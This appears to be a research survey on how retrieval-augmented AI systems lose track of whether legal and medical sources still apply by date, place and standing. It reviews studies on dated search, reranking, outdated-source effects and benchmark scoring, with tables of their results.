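A system that searches for documents before it answers can lose scope information at several steps, and fixing one step may do little for the others. Suppose a user asks for the standard French corporate tax rate for a financial year that began on 1 January 2018. Article 219 of the tax code set it at 33⅓%. Later versions of the article lowered the rate to 31% for 2019, 28% for 2020, 26.5% for 2021 and 25% from 2022. The table shows how the system handles this question at each step.

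| Step | What happens | What can go missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The developer stores legal texts or web pages | The 2018 wording, or the dates when it applied | Dated versions |
| Search | The system fetches passages that resemble the question | The right version, because all versions of Article 219 look alike | Search that checks dates; approved-source lists |
| Reranking | A language model reorders the passages and passes on the first few | The 2018 version, if the model favours newer dates | Choosing the version by date |
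| Writing | A language model answers from the remaining passages | The limits of a passage that does not mention them | Notes on when a text stopped applying |

Few studies check the steps separately. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) does, using 18 medical experts to examine answers to 200 questions by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Only 22% of the passages that the search returned were relevant, and more than half of the passages the models then used were irrelevant. Answers with search were up to 6% less factual than answers without it. The experts did not assess dates or standing, so these figures show problems that arise before the question of whether a source still applies.

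### What the collection leaves out

Many pages that a search can find were correct when published but are now out of date. In *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, Bui and Tran (2026) linked 109,543 questions and answers from Vietnam's largest legal portal to the laws they cite. They could trace citations in 78,361 of the answers, and 36% of those cite at least one law that is no longer in force. These are published answers that an AI system might fetch, not AI errors.

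Most of the affected answers, 23,803, cited a law that was in force at publication but that lawmakers later replaced. On 1 January 2025, for example, the portal explained how much leave a husband gets after his wife's caesarean and quoted the social insurance law word for word, but a new law replaced it that July. Another 8,116 answers cited a law that had already expired when they appeared, and 4,817 cited one that had not yet taken effect. An answer with several citations can belong to more than one group. The 36% doesn't measure how often the advice was wrong, because a new law may keep the old rule.

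Even an exact citation can be ambiguous. Vietnamese local authorities each number their own decisions, and 72 of them issued one with the number 01/2024/QĐ-UBND. If a collection stores the number without the authority, a search can return the wrong province's decision. Article numbers can also change when a new code replaces an old one. Article 111 of the 2012 Labour Code covered annual leave, but in the 2019 code it covers weekly breaks, and annual leave is in Article 113.

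Bui and Tran's program works out which law and version a writer meant in three steps:

1. If the citation does not name a law, as in "Article 101 of this Code", the program looks for the name in the surrounding text. This worked for 92% of the 48,649 citations without a name.
2. It picks the version from the law's official number, if the answer gives one, or else from a year in the citation. Failing both, it takes the version in force when the answer appeared.
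3. It compares the wording. It switches to another version if the answer contains at least half of that version's five-word sequences and the match is better by at least 25 percentage points.

The third step changed 2,520 citations. In June 2024, an answer about the summer break of primary school teachers cited Article 111 of the Labour Code. Based on the date, this would be the 2019 code, but only 13% of that article's wording appeared in the answer. The full wording of the 2012 code's article on annual leave did appear, so the portal had quoted a code that lawmakers had replaced more than three years earlier.

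This method identifies the version of the law a writer used, which may not be the version that applied. A search system needs to know both versions for the teacher's answer, or it will label the citation correctly and still pass on outdated law. The method also works only where an answer quotes the law, and the program could confirm just 28% of the cited provisions this way. The dates come from the portal's records rather than the official gazette, and Bui and Tran call the dates for the Criminal Code unreliable.

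### Searching by date

A system that stores every version can still retrieve the wrong one, because most search systems compare texts by similarity, and two versions that differ in one tax rate are almost identical. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) gives the example of a question about the 1999 wording of an article that now mentions housing. The system may return today's text, or several versions with no indication of which applied when. It may also leave the model to piece together the old wording from fragments.

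Cymbler and colleagues split the search into two steps so that their system never has to tell near-identical texts apart by their wording. Their collection holds 32,436 versions of French tax provisions, including 94 of a single article on exempt income. The system first uses similarity and keywords to find the five most likely articles. It then compares the date in the question with the start and end dates of each version.

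Models scored 98.3% with this search and only slightly higher, 99.1%, when the researchers supplied the right article and left the system to choose only the version. Failure to find the article therefore caused about half of the few errors. With a collection of current texts, which lacked the right version, GPT-5.5 scored lower than from memory (8.1% versus 12.0%), although Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher.

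The 98.3% comes with two limits beyond the easy search questions. Outsiders can check the answers but cannot rerun the search, because the company behind it keeps it private. And every question concerned one stated date. Cymbler and colleagues describe three other situations that they did not test, and in each of them a date filter could fail:

- A question that compares the law before and after a reform needs two versions, but a filter set to one date returns one.
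- A question about an article "as it stood before" a certain law contains no date to filter by.
- A collection that includes adopted but future law, as theirs does up to 2031, may return a rule that is not yet in force. A collection of current texts cannot make this mistake.

Gains are smaller on whole court cases. In the Thai experiment by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, searching the law as it stood on the decision date raised scores by less than half a point out of 10, partly because the search still missed about half of the sections the court had used. Someone also has to establish which date counts, as with the German date filter.

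Dated texts are not available for all law either. Fan and colleagues' search tool covers every version of 16 Chinese statutes and relies on the web for the rest, so one answer may combine a dated provision with an undated web page. Akarajaradwong and colleagues name Britain, Australia and Canada among the countries that publish earlier versions of their statutes. Cymbler and colleagues add Germany, but the old versions in the German benchmark had to come from a private website.

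### Limiting the search to approved sources

An approved-source list restricts a search to publishers that the developer trusts, which mainly addresses standing. Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this with three models from the AI search company Perplexity. They asked each of the 130 neurology questions from their earlier study four times in each of two settings. In one setting the models searched the whole web, and in the other they searched only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists rated the answers without knowing which setting each came from. The table shows the percentage they judged correct.

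| Model | Whole web | Approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 78 |
| Sonar-Pro | 80 | 88 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81 | 89 |

OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches its own index of medical literature, got 82% right. The list reduced the share of plainly wrong answers by about a third for Sonar, the weakest model. That share hardly changed for the other two, so most of their gain came from answers that had been partly right.

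Some of the improvement came from the study's design, because the questions were drawn from guidelines on the approved sites. The study also did not check editions, and a filter by site admits superseded guidelines as well as current ones. The list can also cause errors of place. A doctor in Düsseldorf, where the researchers work, would get fewer doubtful web pages but more American guidance. Masanneck and colleagues suggest choosing the list for each question based on the medical field and the user's role. The choice should also depend on the user's country.

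The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender limited its search tool to documents its lawyers already trust. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, who built the tool with the office, write in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) that they considered searching all case law but rejected it as too unreliable without information on whether each case is still good law. The tool searches 2,896 of the office's own appeal briefs, along with internal documents and public directives, some of which warn about overturned cases.

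The briefs go back 25 years, though, and a warning in a separate directive helps only if the lawyer sees it next to the old brief. The tool shows each document's filing date, which at least gives lawyers a reason to check. It returns passages with short summaries instead of written answers because of an earlier trial with Google's NotebookLM. Even with access to a small set of relevant briefs, 66% of NotebookLM's answers to 100 queries had problems, such as invented citations or a failure to deal with the legal context.

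### Do rerankers prefer newer dates?

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone can change the order of search results. Seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba ranked 100 passages for each of 129 web queries. The researchers then added an invented date to the start of each passage, moving forward one year per rank from 1926 for the first to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again.

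The passages in the new top ten were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years "newer" than those in the old one, depending on the model and the set of queries. One year equals one place in the first ranking, so with the largest shift, passages in the new top ten had an average rank of about 10 in the first ranking, compared with 5.5 for the old top ten. Larger models generally moved passages less.

Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour newer content, but the design makes this hard to establish. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so even a random reshuffling would have made it look newer. In a second test, four models chose between two equally relevant passages. When the researchers dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, the models changed their choice in 9% to 25% of pairs on average. Some of these changes may come from adding text to the passages, and a test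 with the same date on both would show how many. The models are also old, so the results are a poor estimate of how current rerankers behave, though they are a good reason to test them.

If a system's sources are often outdated, its developer may want a preference for newer ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, built one into a reranker with a fixed formula:

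Score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing or being replaced

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The formula was tested on questions whose right answer had changed, each with one current and two outdated documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that failed to give the current rule or advice.

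| Questions and model | Similarity only | With recency |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 54 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70 | 61 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 56 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62 | 53 |

Despite that gain, more than half of the answers still failed. Without dates on the documents, the change ranged from a 4-point gain to a 1-point loss. With wrong dates, the reranker never selected the current document, so it did worse than similarity alone. The formula would also make the question about corporate tax in 2018 harder to answer correctly, because it gives the current version of Article 219 a higher recency score than the version that applies to that year.

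### When an outdated passage overrides what a model knows

A model that receives an outdated passage may still know the right answer from training. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether that knowledge keeps the passage from misleading it, using 317 questions about law, medicine, software and the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped well, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. The model answers each question first without documents, then with one outdated recommendation.

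Poisoning rate = (answers that become wrong with the outdated recommendation) / (answers that were right without it)

The table shows this rate, in percent, for two small models on medical questions.

| How the outdated recommendation appeared | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| With its year | 37 | 30 |
| With its year and the label "most current" | 61 | 34 |
| With its year and an instruction to follow it | 75 | 66 |
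| With the year, the label and the instruction | 76 | 66 |

The instruction was to prefer the document to the model's prior knowledge. The prompt in the German benchmark included a similar instruction to rely only on the texts provided. A developer might add such an instruction to prevent invented facts, but it can also make scope errors more likely.

Outdated sources can mislead stronger models too. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of the medical questions correctly on its own, but changed 74 of its 83 correct answers when given an outdated recommendation. In law, it changed 12 of 46. These tests probably included the instruction, so the rates partly measure how readily the model follows instructions. Each document was also a single line with a year and a recommendation, whereas a real guideline would contain more clues to its age. The 30% and 37% in the first row are better evidence of misplaced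 trust, although they come from small models released in 2024.

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, used full legal texts. Their 1,127 multiple-choice questions ask how one act of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, with the real documents, and with versions in which the researchers had subtly changed dates, scope or the relation between the acts. The prompt allowed models to disregard a text that seemed misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

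| Model | Memory | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the altered texts led the two stronger models to specific wrong answers. On questions about express repeals, Gemini's accuracy fell from 98.8% with the real documents to 7.1% with the altered ones.

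Molfetta and colleagues argue that larger models are worse at resisting misleading sources. The trend is weak, since the smallest model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, scored only 17.7% with altered texts. Llama may have done better because it used documents less in general, as it also made less use of the real ones. The paper also describes the weakness as most severe in law, but altered texts lowered Gemini's score further on medical questions (from 86.9% from memory to 18.8%) than on legal ones.

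The altered texts were forged to mislead, so these results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a genuine old statute. A model with no other source also has little reason to reject a plausible legal text. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should not rely on the model's memory to catch an outdated source, and should deal with the source's scope before the model writes or in the text it receives.

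### Notes on when a text stopped applying

For that last option, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their questions and showed each model the same old recommendation twice. One prompt dated the question to when the recommendation was still valid, and the other dated it to after the recommendation had been replaced. Some prompts also stated, in a sentence or a small table, when the recommendation stopped applying. A model that uses the date properly should give the old answer in the first case and the new one in the second. The table shows how many percentage points less often a model gave the old answer when the question was dated after the replacement. A perfect score is 100.

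| Model | Dates only | Note as a sentence | Note as a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores in the first column partly reflect how hard the task was without a note. A publication date does not show when advice expired, so the models needed medical or legal knowledge from training. With the note, they only had to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly. The small models often failed even with the note, so a developer who uses one cannot rely on notes alone.

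Asking the model to judge whether a source was outdated worked less well. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated recommendation, it gave the superseded advice on 32 of 53 questions it had answered correctly without documents, even though it had labelled all of those recommendations as superseded.

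An expiry note is the most direct remedy at the writing step. It adds only a line to the prompt and, unlike the hints about timing in the Chinese civil-law test, supplies the missing date. But someone has to write it from amendment records, which may be incomplete, and a wrong note could make a capable model reject a valid source. A single expiry date also may not be enough. For example, Germany relaxed the form required for commercial leases on 1 January 2025. A note that the old rule expired that day would have been right for a lease signed that spring but wrong for an unamended lease from 2023, to which the old rule applied for another year.

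## How could scope-faithfulness be scored on its own?

Developers who add a date filter or expiry notes need to check whether their system now cites the wrong version less often. An overall quality score is of little use here because it can also rise when the model invents fewer sources or finds better ones. For example, Vals AI grades the relevance and validity of sources together. Two newer methods for legal AI separate these qualities further, but neither scores scope on its own.

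### Claim, authority and context

Taranukhin and Shwartz want to measure what they call legal warrant. A claim has warrant if the cited authority exists, applies in the right jurisdiction, is current for the date in question, has the legal status the answer gives it, and supports the claim. Since most of these conditions depend on the user's situation, each test question comes with a record of the place, court, date, stage of the case and type of user.

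Annotators first pick out the consequential claims, those that could change what the user does. This includes "File within 30 days" but not a remark that deadlines vary. The annotators then give each claim-source pair one of seven labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the user's case meets all its conditions |
| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source through a definition, cross-reference or exception |
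| Partial support | The source supports a narrower claim, or only one part of this one |
| Contradiction | The source shows that the claim is false in this context |
| No address | The source is on the topic but does not deal with the claim |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply because of its place, date, court or status, or the stage of the case |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none decides the question |

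Counting only the "out of scope" labels would miss some scope errors, because an answer that applies a rule beyond its scope can also be labelled a contradiction or partial support. Taranukhin and Shwartz's example of a contradiction is an answer that presents a standard as controlling when current law rejects it. Their example of partial support is a general deadline that does not cover federal agencies.

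Annotators also judge how the system responded. It can answer, narrow the answer to what the sources support, ask for a missing fact, warn of a likely mistake, decline to draw an unsupported conclusion, or correct a false premise. More than one of these responses can be right for the same question.

The appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs shows why the response needs its own label. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to the user who asks about a 30-day deadline. The first wrongly says yes and cites the 30-day rule, when the user has 60 days. The second only recommends a lawyer. It passes on warrant because it contains no false claim, but fails on response because a well-supported answer was available. The third passes on every label. It gives both deadlines and explains that the longer one applies when a federal agency is a party.

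They did the same for five other prompts, including one on the overruled *Casey* test and one from the tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. The table shows how many of the six answers of each kind passed each check.

| Check | States the usual rule | Refuses | Gives a qualified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Source is on topic | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Source fully supports the sentence | 1 | 6 | 6 |
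| Claim has warrant | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Response is appropriate | 1 | 0 | 6 |

All 18 answers pass the first two checks, although five would mislead the user. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers by hand to try out the labels, so the counts don't measure how often real systems make these errors. The third and fourth rows are also identical. A strict check on support would have caught every answer that failed on warrant, while a lenient check that accepts partial support would have missed three. In this pilot, the response label adds the most.

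Taranukhin and Shwartz say the decisive test is whether warrant records change how systems rank or what developers learn about the systems' faults. They propose starting with 20 to 50 prompts and answers from several public systems.

They would also weight errors by the harm they could do:

Weighted error = (total weight of claims that are unsupported, too broad or out of scope) / (total weight of all consequential claims)

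Suppose an answer makes four correct low-risk claims and gives one wrong deadline. The plain error rate is 20%. If low-risk claims have a weight of 1 and deadlines have a weight of 5, the weighted error rate is 5/9, or 56%. These weights are invented, and a benchmark would have to set its own before testing.

### Existence, fidelity and applicability

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, score the citations in long research reports on Chinese law. Each citation gets three scores from 0 to 1. Existence (E) is whether the source is real, fidelity (F) is whether the report describes it correctly, and applicability (A) is whether it supports the claim next to it. A report's trust score is the average of their product:

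Trust = average of E × F × A over the citations that count

A separate evidence score measures how much legal authority a report offers, whether or not the citations are reliable. The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues gave one Qwen model more search tools for the same 72 tasks.

| Search tools | Evidence | Trust | Cases cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.774 | 4 |
| Statutes | 0.343 | 0.795 | 2 |
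| Statutes and cases | 0.486 | 0.743 | 146 |
| Statutes, cases and web | 0.420 | 0.744 | 73 |

Case search raised the evidence score from 0.343 to 0.486 but lowered trust from 0.795 to 0.743, a trade-off that a single score would not show. With case search, the model cited many more cases, and its fidelity averaged 0.81 for cases, compared with 0.94 for statutes.

However, the trust score gives little information about scope because applicability, despite its name, mostly measures whether a source supports the claim. Its labels are "supports", "partially supports", "overextended inference", "contradicts" and "irrelevant", and none is specific to a wrong date or place. In one published example of an applicability failure, a report cites Article 186 of China's Contract Law for a claim about gifts in divorce agreements. Li and colleagues explain that the article does not support the claim. They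 do not mention that the Civil Code replaced the Contract Law in 2021, so the report may also have cited the wrong version of the law.

The status of a law counts under existence instead. A provision in force scores 1, and one that has expired or is not yet in force scores 0.5, whatever the date of the dispute. In a 2019 dispute governed by the old Contract Law, a report that correctly cites that law gets 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, while one that wrongly cites the Civil Code can get 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, unless the judge of fidelity or applicability notices the date. Foreign laws are not scored, so relying on California law to answer a question about China does not lower an answer's trust score.

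A report without citations gets a trust score of 1. Li and colleagues reason that trust measures only the citations a report contains, and that other scores will show what is missing. The effect is still odd, since Farui, a legal product from Alibaba, had the highest trust score of seven systems (0.913) but an evidence score of only 0.030. Its existence score was the highest of the seven when averaged over reports (0.938) but the lowest when averaged over statute citations (0.657). The difference probably comes from a few reports with many bad citations, because the first average counts every report equally.

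### A separate score for scope

This measure is the report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it on real answers. For each citation, a checker tests existence, then support, then scope, and stops at the first failure. The test of support ignores whether the source applies. In the appeal case, the 30-day rule therefore passes on support and fails on scope, so the mistake counts only once. Graders for *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, similarly mark the dates in an answer separately from the rest of its meaning, so that they penalize a wrong date only once.

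Three scores follow, in which "supported" means real and supported, and "in scope" means real, supported and in scope:

- Citation accuracy = (supported citations) / (all citations)
- Scope score = (citations in scope) / (supported citations)
- Usable share = (citations in scope) / (all citations) = citation accuracy × scope score

The table compares two invented systems.

| Per 100 citations | System A | System B |
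|---|---|---|
| Real | 96 | 90 |
| Real and supported | 90 | 80 |
| Real, supported and in scope | 72 | 76 |
| Citation accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Scope score | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Usable share | 0.72 | 0.76 |

An ordinary citation test would favour A, but B gives its users more citations they can rely on. The scope score also shows how many wrong citations a careful reader would still trust after opening every link and discarding the invented sources and those that do not support the answer. With A, one in five of the remaining citations would be wrong for the question, compared with one in 20 with B.

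The scope score should be reported with the other two scores. If only ten of a system's 100 citations were supported, and all ten were in scope, the system would have a perfect scope score but a usable share of 0.10.

Counting the errors by type shows what to fix. Suppose 13 of A's supported citations are applied at the wrong date, four in the wrong place and three with the wrong standing. That makes 20 errors in 18 citations, because two citations have two errors each. B has one error of date, two of place and one of standing. A's developers should start with dated legal texts, while a date filter would do little for B.

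The appeal case fits none of these three types, since the 30-day rule is current, federal and binding. The rule doesn't fit the user's circumstances, because the opponent is a federal agency. A benchmark can add a fourth type for such cases, but it should count only conditions stated in the source or a related provision. Otherwise the type would include every mistake in applying law to facts.

The score covers only citations, so a benchmark should also count consequential claims that have no citation, like those in some of Westlaw's answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz's method makes this easier because it starts from the claims.

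### What the checker needs in its database

Even checking whether a citation exists depends on the database used. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the same 400 answers to Ukrainian legal questions against two versions of a database of statutes cited in court decisions. With the smaller version, the four AI models that wrote the answers appeared to invent 15% to 21% of their citations. With the larger version, built ten weeks later, the figure was 0.1% to 1.1%. Checks against the smaller database also flagged 54 citations by a fifth system, all of which were real.

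One of the last few flagged citations was to Article 261 of the Labour Code. The code runs to Article 265, but no stored edition contained Article 261. It may have been repealed, and Ovcharov could not tell whether the model had cited old law or made up a number.

If a repealed section is missing from the database, a citation to it will count as invented, which lowers citation accuracy but doesn't affect the scope score. A checker therefore needs the old texts and the dates on which they applied. The benchmark should publish how much law its database covers and keep a copy of the database. A routine update overwrote Ovcharov's smaller database, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison.

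Ovcharov defines a score for whether a law was in force on the relevant date, but does not calculate it. In the proposed formula, relevance and validity in time each make up half of a real citation's score. A citation to a relevant but outdated law would therefore still get half the full score.

### Matched pairs

If most test questions concern current law, a system that always cites the newest version will get a high scope score. A fairer test includes two versions of each question that differ only in the date or the place and have different right answers. The system gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

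The German tenant's email, which was valid in February 2025 but not a year earlier, can be turned into a pair of questions, one for each date. A system that always applies the newest rule gets only the 2025 question right. It scores 50% if the questions are scored separately, but zero if both answers must be right to earn credit. A system that always applies the older rule gets the same scores. A pair can also differ in place. The 16-year-old who buys an online membership could live in Los Angeles in one question and Munich in the other, and a system that applies California law to both would score zero on the pair.

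Pair scores can be much lower than ordinary accuracy because both answers must be right. A model that answers 90% of the newer versions and 30% of the older ones correctly averages 60%, but it can get at most 30% of the pairs right. Two yes-or-no guesses will still both be right a quarter of the time. Requiring the right version of the source as well as the right outcome would prevent most of these lucky passes.

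A benchmark also needs control pairs, in which the date changes but the answer stays the same. Without them, a system could score well by changing its answer whenever the question gives an older date. Amendments that changed only a law's wording, which were common in the Thai cases, are a good source of controls.

Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend near-miss variants that change the place, date or type of party. Their pilot contains one such pair, in which the opponent is a federal agency in one question and a private company in the other. A system that always answers "30 days" would get one of the two questions right but receive no credit for the pair.

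*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on Korean law, gives the model a summary of a real judgment and a description of a later change in the law, then asks in which period a court could reach a similar result. Some of the judgments rest on the old rule, so a model that always favors new law will get those questions wrong. But each question describes the change, so the benchmark does not test whether the model would identify it unprompted.

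### Changing a date without contradictions

Changing one date in a real case can make the text contradict itself. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) had this problem in *Time as Structure* with British employment cases, where a claim must arrive within a fixed period after the dismissal. They moved the dismissal date in each judgment, but other sentences still gave the original month or mentioned a letter sent the day before. The models they tested answered these texts without pointing out the contradictions.

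In the corrected version, Zhyrko and colleagues moved the dismissal and all earlier events together, and kept the dates of the conciliation and the court claim fixed. A program then searched for leftover references to the old date. They produced 61 versions of each of seven test cases, 427 in total, spaced one day apart and centred on the point at which the claim becomes late.

This experiment changes the facts and keeps the law fixed, but the design would work just as well for a change in the law. A system that follows the rule should change its verdict exactly once in each of the seven cases. Gemma 4 E4B changed its verdict 68 times in total and Llama 3.1 8B 117 times. Their ordinary accuracy scores, 65% and 60%, would not show how erratic they were. Both are small models, so these results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

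Zhyrko and colleagues treat this as a test of seven cases, because a system that misreads the original judgment will usually fail on most of its 61 versions. The same applies to matched pairs. Twenty variants of the tenant's email still count as one case, so a benchmark needs to cover many different legal changes before its average is informative.

### Questions without a single right answer

If a question names no place, the checker cannot tell whether the cited law applies. If the answer states its assumption, as in "if you live in California, you have until Friday", the checker can score it against California law. An answer that gives the deadline without naming a place should count as out of scope, because the reader cannot tell whether it applies to them. The response label then records whether the system should have asked about the place. Dates are easier, since a question about what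 to do now normally concerns current law.

A system should get credit for disclosing a limit only if the reader can act on it. "Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing" shows the tenant when the rule applied. "Laws may vary" is too vague to help, and if it earned credit, every system could avoid scope errors by adding it to each answer. Even a specific limit doesn't guarantee a useful answer. If the tenant writes from Munich and the system gives a correct explanation, clearly labeled as California law, the citation is in scope for the claim it supports, but the response fails because it doesn't help the tenant.

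Lawyers sometimes disagree about which version of a law governs, for example when an exception to non-retroactivity might apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz want benchmarks to record such disagreement instead of forcing a label. An answer should gain credit for presenting the question as open and lose credit for presenting one side as settled. It seems best to exclude citations to disputed versions from the main scope score and publish how many there are. A large number would suggest that the score covers only the easy part of the law.

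### Refusals and missing citations

A system can also avoid scope errors by answering fewer questions, which can change how it compares with other systems. Zhyrko and colleagues developed a method in which a language model extracts the dates from a judgment and ordinary code calculates the deadline. With Gemma as the extractor, the method answered two thirds of the 427 versions. On the versions that both the method and Gemma alone answered, the method was right 90.2% of the time and Gemma alone 61.2%. When refusals were counted as errors, Gemma alone did slightly better, at 64.6% against 60.4%.

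Both figures are useful. A lawyer who can research the unanswered questions by hand may prefer the method that is right when it answers, while a tenant with no other help may need an answer to every question. A scope benchmark should report results with and without refusals. In a matched pair, a refusal on either question should earn no credit, but the benchmark should record it separately from a wrong answer.

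An answer without citations has no scope score, because there is nothing to divide by. Setting the score to 1, as in LegalCiteTrust, would reward systems for leaving sources out. It is better to leave the score blank and report the share of questions that received at least one usable citation.

### How many citations, and at what cost?

With 100 citations from each invented system, some of the differences between A and B could be due to chance. If the citations are independent, the 95% interval for the gap in scope scores runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain B's lead. The gap in usable share is just 4 points, and it would take more than 900 citations from each system for an interval around that gap to exclude zero. Citations in the same answer often share an error, which raises the number needed further.

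Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 prompts, with three answers each, would take 125 to 250 expert hours. It would contain 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claim and source, so each pair would take about five minutes. At that rate, checking 900 citations from each of two systems would take about 150 hours. Their estimate comes from a small pilot in a narrow field, and they expect hard cases to take longer.

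Much of this work needs doing only once. The dates, territory and court of a source stay the same whichever system cites it, so a benchmark can store them. With matched pairs, most of the work comes at the start, because someone has to find legal changes that alter an outcome and write the cases. Prior and colleagues kept fewer than half of the 697 German cases they checked. Automated scoring is far cheaper. One LegalCiteTrust run over 72 reports costs about 10 yuan and takes two hours, but LegalCiteTrust's labels would need a field for scope.

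Annotators will probably agree more on some fields than on others. When two legal experts labelled the same statute citations for LegalCiteTrust, they agreed on existence every time, on applicability 88% of the time and on fidelity 80% of the time. They did not label scope itself. Annotators can usually look up whether a German section was in force on a given day, so agreement there should be high, but deciding whether a remark in a ruling binds later courts takes legal judgement. Benchmarks should publish agreement for each field, since a high average could hide frequent disagreement about standing.

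### The same record in medicine

The same record can be used for medicine with few changes. The date becomes the date of treatment, and the court becomes the medical society or health agency. The table shows the completed record for a hypothetical answer about the tenant's email and for the answer in which Mistral cited an old Cochrane review.

| Field | Tenant's email | Probiotics for premature babies |
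|---|---|---|
| Claim | The emailed objection is invalid | Probiotics reduce the risk of a dangerous bowel disease |
| Source | Section 574b, wording until the end of 2024 | Cochrane review from 2014 |
| As-of date | 20 February 2025 | Date of the question, after the 2023 update |
| Exists | Yes | Yes |
| Supports the claim | Yes | Yes |
| Applies in time | No, amended on 1 January 2025 | No, the 2023 update found the evidence too uncertain |
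| Applies in place | Yes | Yes |
| Has the standing claimed | Yes | Yes, apart from its age |

Both citations would count towards citation accuracy and against the scope score.

Matched pairs work in medicine too. For date, a pair could use the woman whose diagnosis changed between the Korean obesity guidelines of 2022 and 2024. For place, a patient with a suspected stroke could be in Boston in one version and in Lyon in the other. For standing, the question can stay the same while the source changes. For example, the model could be given a paper with and without its retraction notice, and its answer should rely on the paper only when the notice is absent.

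New guideline editions seldom have an exact start date, so a benchmark should avoid dates within a few months of publication. Test writers should choose cases where the new edition rules out the old advice, or accept both the old and new answers. They should also check for recent drug approvals that the guideline does not yet include.

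## Can an automated judge tell whether a source still applies?

Checking thousands of citations by hand is too slow for most developers, so they would need to automate much of it. Cymbler and colleagues could score French tax answers with a simple program because each right answer was a figure. But most legal and medical answers are arguments, and a simple program cannot tell whether an answer applies the old wording of section 574b or only describes its history. That takes an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answer.

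The judge also needs a record of what replaced the cited source and when, because the source itself seldom contains this information. The old wording of section 574b doesn't show that parliament later changed it, and the judge may not have learned of the change in training. In a pilot on technical standards reported in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge 24 answers that cited replaced documents, without showing it the documents. It objected to all 24 but gave the replacement as the reason for only 11.

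### Records and their gaps

Four kinds of record cover most of the sources discussed so far.

| Record | What it lists | How it can be late or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Dated statute collection | Versions of each provision, with start and end dates | The publisher adds an amendment late, or leaves out a transitional rule |
| Legal citator, such as Shepard's or KeyCite | Later decisions that overruled, criticized or distinguished a case | A new decision is missing until the publisher processes it, and a case in good standing may quote an overruled one |
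| Guideline register | Editions from each medical body | It lists whole editions while the body revises single recommendations, or a new drug approval overtakes the current edition |
| Retraction database | Papers that journals have withdrawn | No database has every retraction, and publishers label them differently |

A gap in a register is dangerous because a replaced document with no entry looks the same as a current one. Shah and colleagues note that consolidated texts lag behind new rules and that a register covers only the documents its makers started from.

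Where no record exists, a developer can have a model build one, but the model can add false entries. Shah and colleagues used an AI system to extract 186 links between old and new clauses in Indian rules on rooftop solar power. In a random sample of 34 links, human checkers confirmed 25, corrected the type of change in four, and found no change in five. The check did not cover links the system missed, so their number is unknown.

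### Four answers for each replacement

For their main test, Shah and colleagues used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards and guidance. The RFC index reliably records whether a new RFC replaces an older one or only updates it and leaves it in force. The team drew 48 replacements from this index and used it as the answer key.

RFC 6312, for example, is a July 2011 guide to using a newer type of internet address in mobile networks. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. The question is which document covers this topic on a given date, and the judge has to assess whether an answer citing one of them is valid. The table shows the four answers the team wrote for each replacement.

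| Document cited | Date in the question | Right verdict | Which faulty judge fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replaced RFC 6312 | October 2026 | Outdated | One that accepts any document on the right topic |
| Its successor, RFC 6342 | October 2026 | Valid | One that objects to everything |
| RFC 6312 | Before August 2011 | Valid | One that objects to old documents without comparing dates |
| An older RFC that a newer one only updated | After the update | Valid | One that treats any newer document on the topic as a replacement |

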